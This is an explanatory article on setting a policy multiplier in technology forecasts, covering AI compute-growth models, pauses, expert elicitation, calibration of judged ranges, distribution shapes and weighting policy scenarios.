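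The delay also depends on whether the input keeps growing. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. One rule cuts the share of a lab's computing that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which reduces research capacity by a factor of about 2.5. In the model, this stretches the period from 18 months to 30. A constant speed multiplier of 0.4 would stretch it to 45, but the lab's total computing doubles every six months, which makes up much of the loss. By the paper's formula, the delay could never exceed about 16 months, the time research capacity takes to grow 2.5-fold, so over long horizons the rule acts more like a fixed delay than a lasting cut in speed.

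Growing inputs also shorten the delay from a pause. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start moves the end from month 18 to about month 23, because the lab resumes with four times the computing it had when it stopped. A pause that begins in month 12 moves the end to about month 27, because the lab has more computing by then and each idle month loses more research. These figures assume the lab can use all of its new computing as soon as the pause ends.

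A pause may also end before its official date. In Gan's example, two rival countries agree to stop advancing AI while their computing keeps growing. The trailing country needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats from the first day, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring, and after about month 19 the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperating. The payoffs are illustrative, so the date is not a prediction. But a forecaster who sets m to zero for three years assumes that the agreement will hold that long.

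Wartime data give some idea of how policies that act on production affect costs. During the Second World War, demand for military products came largely from the war, not from falling prices. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used this as a natural experiment in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and found that production experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If the split were exactly equal in the running example, a policy that halved the growth of production would multiply the speed by 0.75, and arrival would take 6.7 years.

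A policy that speeds up one stage of a project has a smaller effect on the whole. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, divides a chip project into five stages, with hypothetical shares of the total time and hypothetical gains from AI tools. In the central case, specification and design go four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but the whole project goes only 1.47 times as fast. Fabrication, which takes 20% of the original time, hardly speeds up. A subsidy for design tools would therefore need a much smaller multiplier than the gain its recipients report.

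### Deriving the factor from growth in computing

A forecaster can calculate the multiplier from a causal model instead of setting it by judgment. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used such a model to estimate how much later METR's time horizon would reach various lengths if growth in computing power slowed. The slowdown they studied comes from a company's spending plans, but the same method works for a law that limits computing.

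They assume that the horizon depends on training compute (the calculations used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A 1% increase in either raises the horizon by s percent. In growth rates,

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs ever more experiments to keep improving its algorithms at the same rate. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows at a constant multiple, r, of the growth in experimental compute. If labs also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, and

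growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues then observe that the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model, s must have been constant too. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The policy multiplier is then the future growth rate of compute divided by its past rate, both measured on a log scale. Suppose a law slows the growth of compute from fourfold to threefold a year. The multiplier is ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79, and arrival in the running example takes 6.3 years. If compute were instead halved once and then grew at its old rate, the horizon would be lower, but its long-run growth rate would be unchanged.

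As with experience curves, two steady historical trends can't show that one causes the other. The proportional relationship comes from the model.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If s is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. At that slope, ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. However, the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. They call the evidence consistent with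 the theory but not decisive. They also tested only the effect of training compute, not whether experiments limit the progress of algorithms.

The model takes future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It then gives a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. In the running example, halving the speed from year 2 likewise delays a threshold 3 doublings away by one year and a threshold 8 doublings away by six years.

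The forecast dates are already outdated. Without a slowdown, a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 would grow to one month by early 2028, even at METR's slowest estimated rate. METR's shorter doubling times since 2023 also weaken the claim that the horizon has grown at a constant rate. Unless compute growth sped up to match, something other than compute has contributed to the faster progress.

The derivation replaces a broad judgement about how much a policy will slow AI with a narrower judgement about how much it will slow the growth of compute. Forecasters can check the narrower judgement against chip sales and spending plans long before the technology arrives. They can also use a web tool from Whitfill and colleagues to enter a full path for compute, including the policy's start and expiry dates.

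In exchange, the forecaster has to accept the model's assumptions, some of which greatly affect the forecast. If each increase in compute brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Including human researchers makes less difference. On a rough estimate, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

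Assuming that compute limits research, however many human or AI researchers there are, could change the answer completely. This assumption rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate without any growth in compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research as a set of tasks that AI systems gradually take over from people. With compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, such an explosion occurs in 49% of its simulated cases. That model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, the main constraint in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If a law froze the total amount of compute, progress would slow towards zero in Whitfill and colleagues' model but could still accelerate in the other. A forecaster who uses only Whitfill and colleagues' formula will get a simulation interval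 that excludes this acceleration.

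## Choosing the multiplier's central value and spread

The running example gives m a median of 0.8 and a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.28. In a real forecast, the best basis for these numbers is the measured effects of similar policies. If no such measurements exist, a forecaster can look at how much the speed of progress has varied in the past, ask a panel of experts, or guess. The spread needs at least as much care as the median, because people who set ranges by judgement usually make them much too narrow.

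### Measured effects of comparable policies

The forecaster lists past policies of the same kind before looking up their effects, so that policies with dramatic effects aren't overrepresented. For each policy, they divide the speed of growth under the policy by the speed without it, measuring both on a log scale. The median and spread of these ratios become the median and spread of the multiplier m.

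*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which war or another shock suddenly raised demand for a complex product. It compares the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column of the table converts these figures into the ratio of speeds needed for m.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio of multiples | Ratio of speeds |
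|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | undefined |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | undefined |

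Denain and Rivière conclude that such shocks accelerate growth by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. But their factor multiplies the yearly growth multiple rather than the speed of growth. If a quantity doubles every year, a factor of 1.4 raises its growth to 2.8-fold a year, which is 1.49 times the speed. If it grows by 10% a year, the same factor raises its growth to 54% a year, which is 4.5 times the speed. Entering 1.4 as m would therefore be roughly right in the first case but far too low in the second.

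Four of the six cases give a usable ratio; the other two started from almost no growth. The four ratios have a geometric mean of 2.6, and their natural logs have a standard deviation of 0.44. To predict a fifth case from these four, the forecaster again needs Student's t distribution, which gives a 90% range of 0.8 to 8.3. Although all four shocks were strong and pushed in the same direction, this range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

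Before-and-after comparisons also count the effects of everything else that changed at the time as effects of the shock. These cases are on the list because production surged, so failed mobilisations are missing. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the cases are an optimistic or pessimistic guide for robots. A robot that could do most manual work might attract far more capital than any wartime product, but wartime governments could order whole industries to convert.

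The choice of comparable cases is a judgement that can determine the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a forecast by Tom Davidson that uses the record of other ambitious research goals to estimate when AI will match people across most tasks. Davidson's comparison groups included famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed work. According to the explainer, the choice of groups "makes a really big difference to the final conclusions". Treating each calendar year as one attempt, Davidson estimated the chance of success by 2036 at 1.5% on the low end and 9% on the high end.

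### How much the speed has varied before

When no comparable policy exists, forecasters can still use the technology's own record to judge how large a change of speed would be normal. Şener, Kocuk and Yüksel (2026), in *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation*, needed future equipment costs to plan a university campus's switch to clean energy. They calculated the logarithm of the improvement in cost and efficiency over every five-year window in the historical record. They then sorted the windows into a fast and a slow cluster and used each cluster's share of the windows as its probability.

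For solar panels, cost fell to 0.551 of its starting value in a fast window (probability 0.667) and to 0.856 in a slow one (0.333). For lithium-ion batteries, it fell to 0.348 in a fast window (0.464) and to 0.634 in a slow one (0.536). These ratios multiply cost, but m multiplies speed, so they need to be converted. Dividing each log improvement by the technology's probability-weighted average gives speed multipliers of 1.33 (fast) and 0.35 (slow) for solar, and 1.44 and 0.62 for batteries.

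With the solar figures in the running example, the technology arrives in 3.8 years at the fast speed and in 14.4 years if the slow speed lasts. But Şener and colleagues draw a new speed for every five-year stage, and if a fast stage follows the slow one, the technology arrives after 7.5 years. So the forecaster also has to decide how long a change of speed lasts.

The method needs no opinions about the future, but it has weaknesses:

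- **Overlap.** Neighbouring windows share four of their five years. The battery probabilities match 13 and 15 windows out of 28, and a record of that length holds only six windows that don't overlap.
- **Two values.** The clusters discard all variation within them, so the model can't produce a five-year period slower than the average slow one.
- **Cause.** The multipliers describe technological progress for whatever reason, and policy is only one of the reasons.
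- **Double counting.** The yearly shocks in the trend model already represent some of the same variation. If the forecaster adds a multiplier with this spread, the simulation includes it twice.

These multipliers are therefore most useful as a check on a forecaster's estimate. For example, a forecaster who claims that a modest new regulation will cut the speed to 0.3 times the baseline predicts a bigger slowdown than solar power had in a typical slow period.

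### Structured elicitation

Elicitation means getting numerical judgements from experts by a fixed procedure. The obvious alternative, putting the experts in a room to talk it over, is a bad one. Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warns that unstructured meetings typically harm accuracy while making people more confident, partly because participants defer to the boss. A workable procedure for m has five steps:

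1. Write a precise question. For example: "Assume the licensing law takes effect in January and stays in force. By what factor will it change the average speed of growth until arrival, compared with the past ten years?" The chance that the law passes belongs elsewhere in the model.
2. Choose experts who gain nothing from a high or low answer, and try out the wording on a few people first. Armstrong recommends both, as well as asking the question in more than one form.
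3. Have each expert answer alone. Ask for the low and high ends as separate questions ("What value is m 95% likely to exceed?"), then for the median.
4. Show everyone the anonymous answers with their reasons, and let people revise. Repeated rounds of this kind are called the Delphi method.
5. Combine the final distributions.

Averaging experts' percentiles can hide their disagreement, which is usually the most informative thing about a panel. Suppose one expert gives m a median of 0.6 and a 90% range of 0.50 to 0.72, and another gives a median of 1.0 and a range of 0.83 to 1.20. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 0.67 to 0.96, which excludes both medians. If each simulation run instead picks one of the two experts at random and draws from that expert's distribution, the 90% range is 0.52 to 1.15, which includes both.

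A survey described in Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* asked wind-power experts for a median forecast, a low-cost case with a 10% chance of still lower costs, and a high-cost case with a 10% chance of higher ones. The experts expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. They predicted falls of 54% to 64% in the low-cost case, and slower declines or even a temporary rise in the high-cost case. The survey asked about costs, not about a policy, but the same three questions would work for m.

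Armstrong mainly criticizes expert panels for being too influenced by the current situation. A panel that meets the week after a government announces export controls may well exaggerate the controls' effect. For policies whose effect depends on how companies and governments react to each other, Armstrong suggests having people act out the negotiation. Role playing predicted the outcome better than unaided opinion in seven of eight real conflicts and equally well in the other.

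### Panels of simulated experts

Good expert panels take months and cost money, so some researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition. The model chose 15 factors, such as policy stringency and public acceptance, and gave each three possible states. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, on a scale from −3 to +3, and gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5.

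The confidence codes set the spread, with a code of 5 becoming a standard deviation of 0.2 and a code of 1 becoming 1.5. The simulated panel also agreed to widen these spreads over time, to 1.5 times their original size by 2050. A Monte Carlo simulation drew scores from the resulting distributions 10,000 times to produce pathways to 2050. A second simulated panel picked one pathway, and a third turned it into numbers such as carbon prices, with low and high values that Ross and Ross say modellers can use directly.

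The method is fast, and anyone can inspect the reasoning in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross did not compare the simulated panel with human experts or with outcomes, so the study gives no evidence that the ranges are accurate. The instructions told the five characters to argue and not agree too quickly, yet one model wrote all five parts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people with separate careers. The rule that turns a confidence code of 5 into a standard deviation of 0.2 is also an unvalidated input. A forecaster who wants to use such a panel for m should first ask it for ranges on many quantities that became known only after the model's training ended, and count how many of the true values fall inside them.

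### The modeller's own guess

If no other method works, the modeller picks the median and range. It is sensible to write these down, with the reasons for them, before running the simulation, because it's tempting to adjust an input after seeing the date it produces.

Epoch AI, a research group, relied heavily on this source in its 2023 Direct Approach, a simulation of when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The simulation compares the computing power available each year with the amount required. The amount required depends partly on how much text a human judge must read to reliably tell a model's work from an expert's. Epoch AI polled its staff to set an 80% range for this length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The staff anchored the range to the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens.

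A second polled input, the "slowdown factor", is how many times more text a human judge needs than a statistically ideal judge would. Despite its name, it is not a policy multiplier. The polled values had a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

The closest equivalent to m in the Direct Approach is the "domain transfer multiplier". Epoch AI multiplied the measured rate of improvement in computer vision algorithms by a factor obtained by polling to get the rate for the more general AI it was forecasting. The published settings give this factor a median of 0.66 and a 90% range of 0.30 to 1.48. That range is considerably wider than the running example's, although it concerns a purely technical question.

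Colleagues tend to have read the same papers, so their agreement is weak evidence. Epoch AI seems to have recognised this problem for one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. The original estimate came from an internal poll, with an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 powers of ten a year. In July 2023 Epoch AI replaced the poll with an estimate from computer vision, which after a further revision ranged from 0.244 to 0.775. The range based on data was about a third wider and reached much lower. Policy multipliers often have no measured trend to switch to, and AI 2027 also had to rely on judgement for some of its parameters.

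### From three percentiles to a distribution

Whatever the source, the simulation needs a full distribution, and the forecaster usually has three percentiles. The first check is whether the median sits in the middle on a log scale. In the running example both ends are a factor of 1.6 from the median, so a lognormal distribution fits all three numbers exactly, with the σ of 0.286 used so far. The general formula for σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is

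σ = ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile) / (2 × 1.645)

For the 10th and 90th percentiles, 1.282 replaces 1.645, and for the 15th and 85th, 1.036 does. Epoch AI's slowdown factor also passes the check, with ratios of 5.40 below the median and 5.46 above it, and its σ is about 1.63. The fitted 90% range runs from about 3.6 to 780. Both endpoints follow from the lognormal shape, because they lie beyond the percentiles that people in the poll gave.

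The ratios often don't match. An expert who thinks a law could do great damage but little good might answer 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1. The ratio is 2 below the median and 1.375 above it. A lognormal fitted to the two ends would have a median of 0.66, not the expert's 0.8. Using a different σ on each side reproduces all three answers: ln(2) / 1.645 = 0.42 below the median and ln(1.375) / 1.645 = 0.19 above it. The program draws z from the bell curve as before and multiplies it by 0.42 if it's negative or 0.19 if it's positive.

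A normal distribution is a common but poor choice for m. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 38 in 10,000 draws are zero or negative. A negative m gives an arrival date in the past, so the program sorts these runs among the earliest arrivals, although they represent the harshest policies. Draws just above zero also distort the results, since an m of 0.02 means a wait of 250 years. The average arrival time never converges, however many runs the program does. Discarding the negative draws does not fix this, because values arbitrarily close to zero remain.

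Triangular and uniform distributions avoid negative values by having a fixed minimum and maximum. The table shows the results of setting these to 0.5 and 1.28, with the trend held at one doubling a year.

| Shape of m | Middle 90% of m | Median arrival (years) | Middle 90% of arrivals (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 0.8, σ = 0.286 | 0.50 to 1.28 | 6.25 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Normal, mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.31 to 1.29 | 6.2 | 3.8 to 15.8 |
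| Triangular, from 0.5 to 1.28, peak at 0.8 | 0.61 to 1.14 | 5.9 | 4.4 to 8.2 |
| Uniform, from 0.5 to 1.28 | 0.54 to 1.24 | 5.6 | 4.0 to 9.3 |

The triangular distribution is popular because people find it easy to give a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. But if the expert meant 0.5 and 1.28 as a 90% range, using them as absolute limits removes the outer 10% and concentrates the rest toward the middle, which narrows the arrival range from 6.1 years to 3.8. A uniform distribution ignores the expert's median, since it makes 0.5 as likely as 0.8. Hard limits make sense only where something actually sets a limit. For instance, a law that can only slow a technology down can't have an m above 1.

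### How narrow judged ranges are

Psychologists have often tested how well people estimate ranges, usually by asking for a range around a number the researchers can look up. Moore and Healy review this work in *Trouble With Overconfidence* and report that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Expertise doesn't seem to make people's ranges much more likely to contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for ranges on questions about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and not the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often as novices' ranges.

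Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the main cause of overconfidence is that people give ranges too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. They also found that the wording of the question matters. As *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* recounts, when people were asked for a single 80% range, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they were asked separately for a value they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high, the resulting range contained the truth 57% of the time, even though the two requests are logically identical.

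Other ways of asking for a range also help. In the procedure quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, experts give a realistic low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then state how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Ranges standardised to 80% contained the answer 68.1% of the time. Haran's method divides all possible values into bins and asks for the probability of each, which reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. Both methods may work because they stop people from aiming for a percentage they have no feel for. In a study by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people gave 90% ranges that were too narrow, then estimated almost correctly that only about half of those ranges would be right.

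These hit rates show how far to widen m. In a bell curve, the middle 50% extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the median, and the middle 90% extends 1.645. If the range of 0.5 to 1.28 really holds only 50%, σ is therefore 0.470 / 0.674 = 0.70 instead of 0.286. The true 90% range for m becomes 0.25 to 2.5. Adding the variance of the trend gives

standard deviation of ln T = √(0.486 + 0.018) = 0.71

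and the arrival range becomes 1.9 to 20 years, instead of 3.7 to 10.5. The original range would contain the arrival date only 54% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for each way of asking.

| How people gave the range | Stated | Held the truth | Widen σ by | Arrival range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% range | 90% | about 50% | 2.4 | 1.9 to 20 years |
| One 80% range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 | 1.9 to 21 years |
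| Two separate bounds | 80% | 57% | 1.6 | 2.8 to 13.8 years |
| Range first, confidence afterwards | 80% | 68% | 1.3 | 3.3 to 11.9 years |

Better questions narrow the forecast here about as much as better data does. Using the last method instead of a single range moves the late end of the honest interval eight or nine years earlier.

The widening factors are averages, and most come from questions about facts that already exist. Using them also assumes that the median is right. A forecaster can do better by testing the calibration of the experts who supply m, as in a method Roger Cooke developed. Each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of questions whose answers the organisers know and the expert doesn't. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th,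 and 5% above the 95th. Cooke's method scores how plausible the actual pattern would be for a calibrated expert, and gives more weight to experts who score well and give narrow ranges. Experts below a minimum score get no weight.

Even ten questions can expose serious overconfidence. If a calibrated expert gave a 90% range for each answer, the chance that five or fewer of the ten ranges would contain the correct answer is only 0.16%. For m, suitable questions would ask about the measured effects of past policies. This test screens out people whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, but it can't show that someone who does well on these questions will also do well on a law without precedent.

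### Experts and officials against the record

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, studied six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and cost data. They generated model forecasts from various past years, using cost trends over time or with production, and compared the model and expert forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the models.

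Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the energy sector. If so, the policy multiplier for these technologies was probably above 1, and both kinds of forecast included too little of its effect. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many recent projections are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, the fastest-moving of these technologies. This record is a good reason to hesitate before putting the median of m below 1, which people may do out of habit if they associate "policy" with regulation.

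Official projections offer a longer record. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly outlook with a reference projection and several alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested whether the outlook's past errors would give a better range than its scenarios. They measured the errors between 1985 and 2002 for 18 quantities, including gas prices and electricity sales, and put a bell curve with the same spread as those errors around each later projection. They then scored the curves and the scenarios on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, using a measure that favors narrow forecasts close to the outcome. The bell curves scored better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities.

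Past errors were a good guide to the spread but not to the central value, because shifting the projection to correct for its earlier bias made it less accurate for most quantities. A forecaster whose last three policy multipliers were all too low should therefore widen the spread of the next one but be slow to raise its central value.

The reference projection leaves out future policy changes, so the errors of past reference projections include the effects of policies adopted later. A forecaster with a long record of such projections can use their errors to estimate one spread for both trend and policy, and need not judge the spread of m separately. Adding a judged spread would count policy surprises twice. If the spread of g comes from Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, it already reflects ordinary policy changes, and m needs to cover only unusual ones.

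### When judgement improves a forecast

A forecaster who leaves m at exactly 1 with no spread is still making a judgement, and during a major change in policy it's a bad one. For new technologies, there may be no alternative to expert judgement. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source when nobody has collected data yet.

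The best field evidence on adjusting statistical forecasts by hand comes from company sales forecasts. In 2009 Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, where managers adjusted a computer's forecast when they thought they could improve it. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which the researchers attributed to optimism.

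Large adjustments probably did better because managers made them for a specific reason, such as a coming promotion, that the computer forecast couldn't account for. A new law is the same kind of information, so the finding supports using a policy multiplier when a particular law justifies a large change. It doesn't support small adjustments. Setting m to 0.97 because the political mood has worsened moves arrival in the running example by less than two months, far less than the error in the trend. The finding may not fully apply to technology forecasts, though, because sales managers learn within weeks whether they were right, while technology forecasters may wait a decade.

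Splitting a forecast into trend and policy can make it more or less accurate. According to Armstrong, breaking a quantity into factors and multiplying them improves accuracy when uncertainty is high and the numbers are extreme, because people judge extreme numbers badly. When uncertainty is modest, it can make the forecast worse, because an error in any factor carries through to the result. An expert who already has a good sense of the arrival date might do better to estimate it directly than to supply a multiplier.

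Experts also judge better when the question is closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it will cost. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In checks on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. Overlap is a looser test than coverage, but experts' direct cost forecasts have been poor for new technologies.

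A policy version would ask experts what share of chip sales an export control covers, or how many months it takes to get a licence, and then use measured relationships to convert their answers into m. Lawyers and officials can answer such questions from experience, and their answers can be checked within a year or two. The conversion still needs data on how earlier controls and licences affected progress, and there are few such cases for AI.

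## Averaging over policies or forecasting under each one

An expert who supplies a multiplier for a licensing law assumes that the law takes effect. The forecaster still has to deal with the chance that it won't. The forecaster can give each possible course of policy a probability and average over them to produce a single interval, or publish a separate interval for each course without assigning probabilities to them.

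### Three policies in the running example

Suppose the forecaster replaces the single distribution for m with three policy scenarios, each with a fixed multiplier. The trend keeps its 90% range of 0.80 to 1.25 doublings a year. The forecaster gives each scenario a probability, called its weight, and the weights must add up to 100%.

| Policy scenario | Weight | Multiplier | Median arrival | Middle 90% | Chance of arrival within 7 years |
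|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 25% | 1.25 | 4 years | 3.2 to 5.0 years | over 99.9% |
| Current policy | 50% | 1.0 | 5 years | 4.0 to 6.25 years | 99.3% |
| Restriction | 25% | 0.5 | 10 years | 8.0 to 12.5 years | 0.4% |

To average the scenarios, the program draws one extra random number between 0 and 1 in each run. The run uses the acceleration multiplier if the number is below 0.25, the restriction multiplier if it is above 0.75, and the current-policy multiplier otherwise. The program then draws g and computes T as before. The pooled runs have a median of 5.0 years, and the middle 90% lie between 3.55 and 11.2 years.

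The middle of that range, a little over 7 years, is an unlikely arrival date, which a reader can't tell from the range alone. Under 2% of the runs fall between 6.5 and 7.5 years, because the technology arrives either in roughly three to six years or in roughly eight to twelve, depending on whether the government restricts it. Real policies also vary in strength, which puts more runs between these two periods. If each multiplier can vary by a factor of 1.25 in either direction (as a 90% range), about 5% of runs fall in that one-year window.

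Averaging the multipliers instead of the runs gives a worse forecast. The weighted average of 1.25, 1.0 and 0.5 is 0.94, and using it as the single multiplier gives a median of 5.3 years and a range of 4.3 to 6.7. Only about half of the pooled runs fall within that range, because 0.94 corresponds to a mild slowdown that doesn't occur in any of the three scenarios.

### Why the upper end jumps

The averaged interval can also change in unexpected ways as the weights shift. The next table shows this for a forecaster who moves weight from restriction to current policy.

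| Weight on restriction | Upper end of the 90% range |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11.2 years |
| 10% | 10.0 years |
| 6% | 8.8 years |
| 5% | 7.5 years |
| 4% | 6.7 years |
| 0% | 6.1 years |

Going from 25% to 10% brings the upper end forward by 1.2 years, and going from 10% to 4% brings it forward by another 3.3 years.

The upper end is the date that 5% of all runs exceed. When restriction has a weight of 10%, the latest runs all come from restriction, and half of the restriction runs are above the upper end, so the upper end is restriction's median, 10.0 years. At a weight of 4%, restriction supplies only 4% of all runs, so the other 1% above the upper end comes from the slowest runs under current policy, and the upper end drops to 6.7 years. Since hardly any runs lie between the two groups, the upper end moves quickly from one group to the other as the weight passes 5%.

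Forecasters can't judge the chance of a law finely enough to tell 4% from 6%, yet that difference moves the upper end of the interval by two years. The weight at which the upper end jumps also depends on the conventional choice of interval width. An 80% interval leaves 10% of runs above its upper end, so the jump comes at a weight of about 10%. The chance of arrival within seven years changes much more gradually. It is 75% with a restriction weight of 25%, 90% with a weight of 10%, and 96% with a weight of 4%. A forecaster who averages over policies should give a few such probabilities alongside the interval.

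### Can a policy choice have a probability?

Climate researchers have argued for years over whether anyone should supply such weights. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to give any of them a probability. There were 40 scenarios, built with six computer models, according to Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. As the IPCC (2007) later recounted, it then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the next century, without indicating which part of that range was likelier. The previous upper figure had been 3.5°C, and the increase caused a controversy.

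In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) argued that the world had to assess how likely warming was before it could combat it. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

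van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, summarise the arguments on each side. The scenario team held that social systems differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study, because people choose what happens in them. On this view, a probability assigned in ignorance only disguises the uncertainty as expert opinion. Schneider replied that natural scientists, too, often have to give probabilities for systems that nobody can measure.

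The scenario team's objection is weaker for a technology forecast than for the climate scenarios. Those covered a hundred years and left out climate policy, so the disputed probabilities concerned things like population growth, trade and energy use in the 2080s. A forecaster estimating whether a legislature will pass a licensing law in the next three years can look at the bill, the votes and what happened to similar bills. But an 11-year forecast also depends on what later governments do, and there is much less evidence about that.

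Schneider's side also argued, on practical grounds, that users who need one number will supply the weights themselves. According to the IPCC's 2007 report, they will do so without the established techniques for controlling bias in subjective judgements. Within months of the panel's refusal, others had published their own probabilities. In 2001 the climate scientists Wigley and Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and got a range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Reilly and colleagues used a different method the same year and got 1.1 to 4.5°C.

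Equal weights depend on how the author divides up the possibilities, so they are not neutral. In the running example, they put the chance of arrival within seven years at 67%. Splitting restriction into two scenarios with the same multiplier, say a licensing law and a chip ban, lowers that chance to 50% without any new evidence.

Expert weights don't make the number politically neutral either. Lempert and colleagues point out that decision-makers give the most credence to probabilities that fit their own values and priorities. A minister who opposes regulation can easily dismiss a 25% chance of restriction or substitute a lower one. Still, publishing a weight with reasons gives critics something definite to dispute, which they lack when readers apply their own weights privately.

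The weights have to apply to broad classes of policy. According to the IPCC, Dessai and Hulme argued that any one detailed scenario has a vanishingly small probability because possible futures are endless, but that a scenario representing a cluster of similar ones can be judged more or less likely than another. "Restriction" should therefore mean something like "any set of laws that cuts the speed of progress by more than a quarter", and the other two scenarios should be defined so that every possible policy falls into exactly one of the three.

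### When the forecast changes the policy

Unlike a forecast of a storm, a forecast of a technology can affect its subject by influencing the laws that govern it. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call this reflexive human behaviour, meaning actions people take because of the information itself, and judge it "largely intractable" for prediction.

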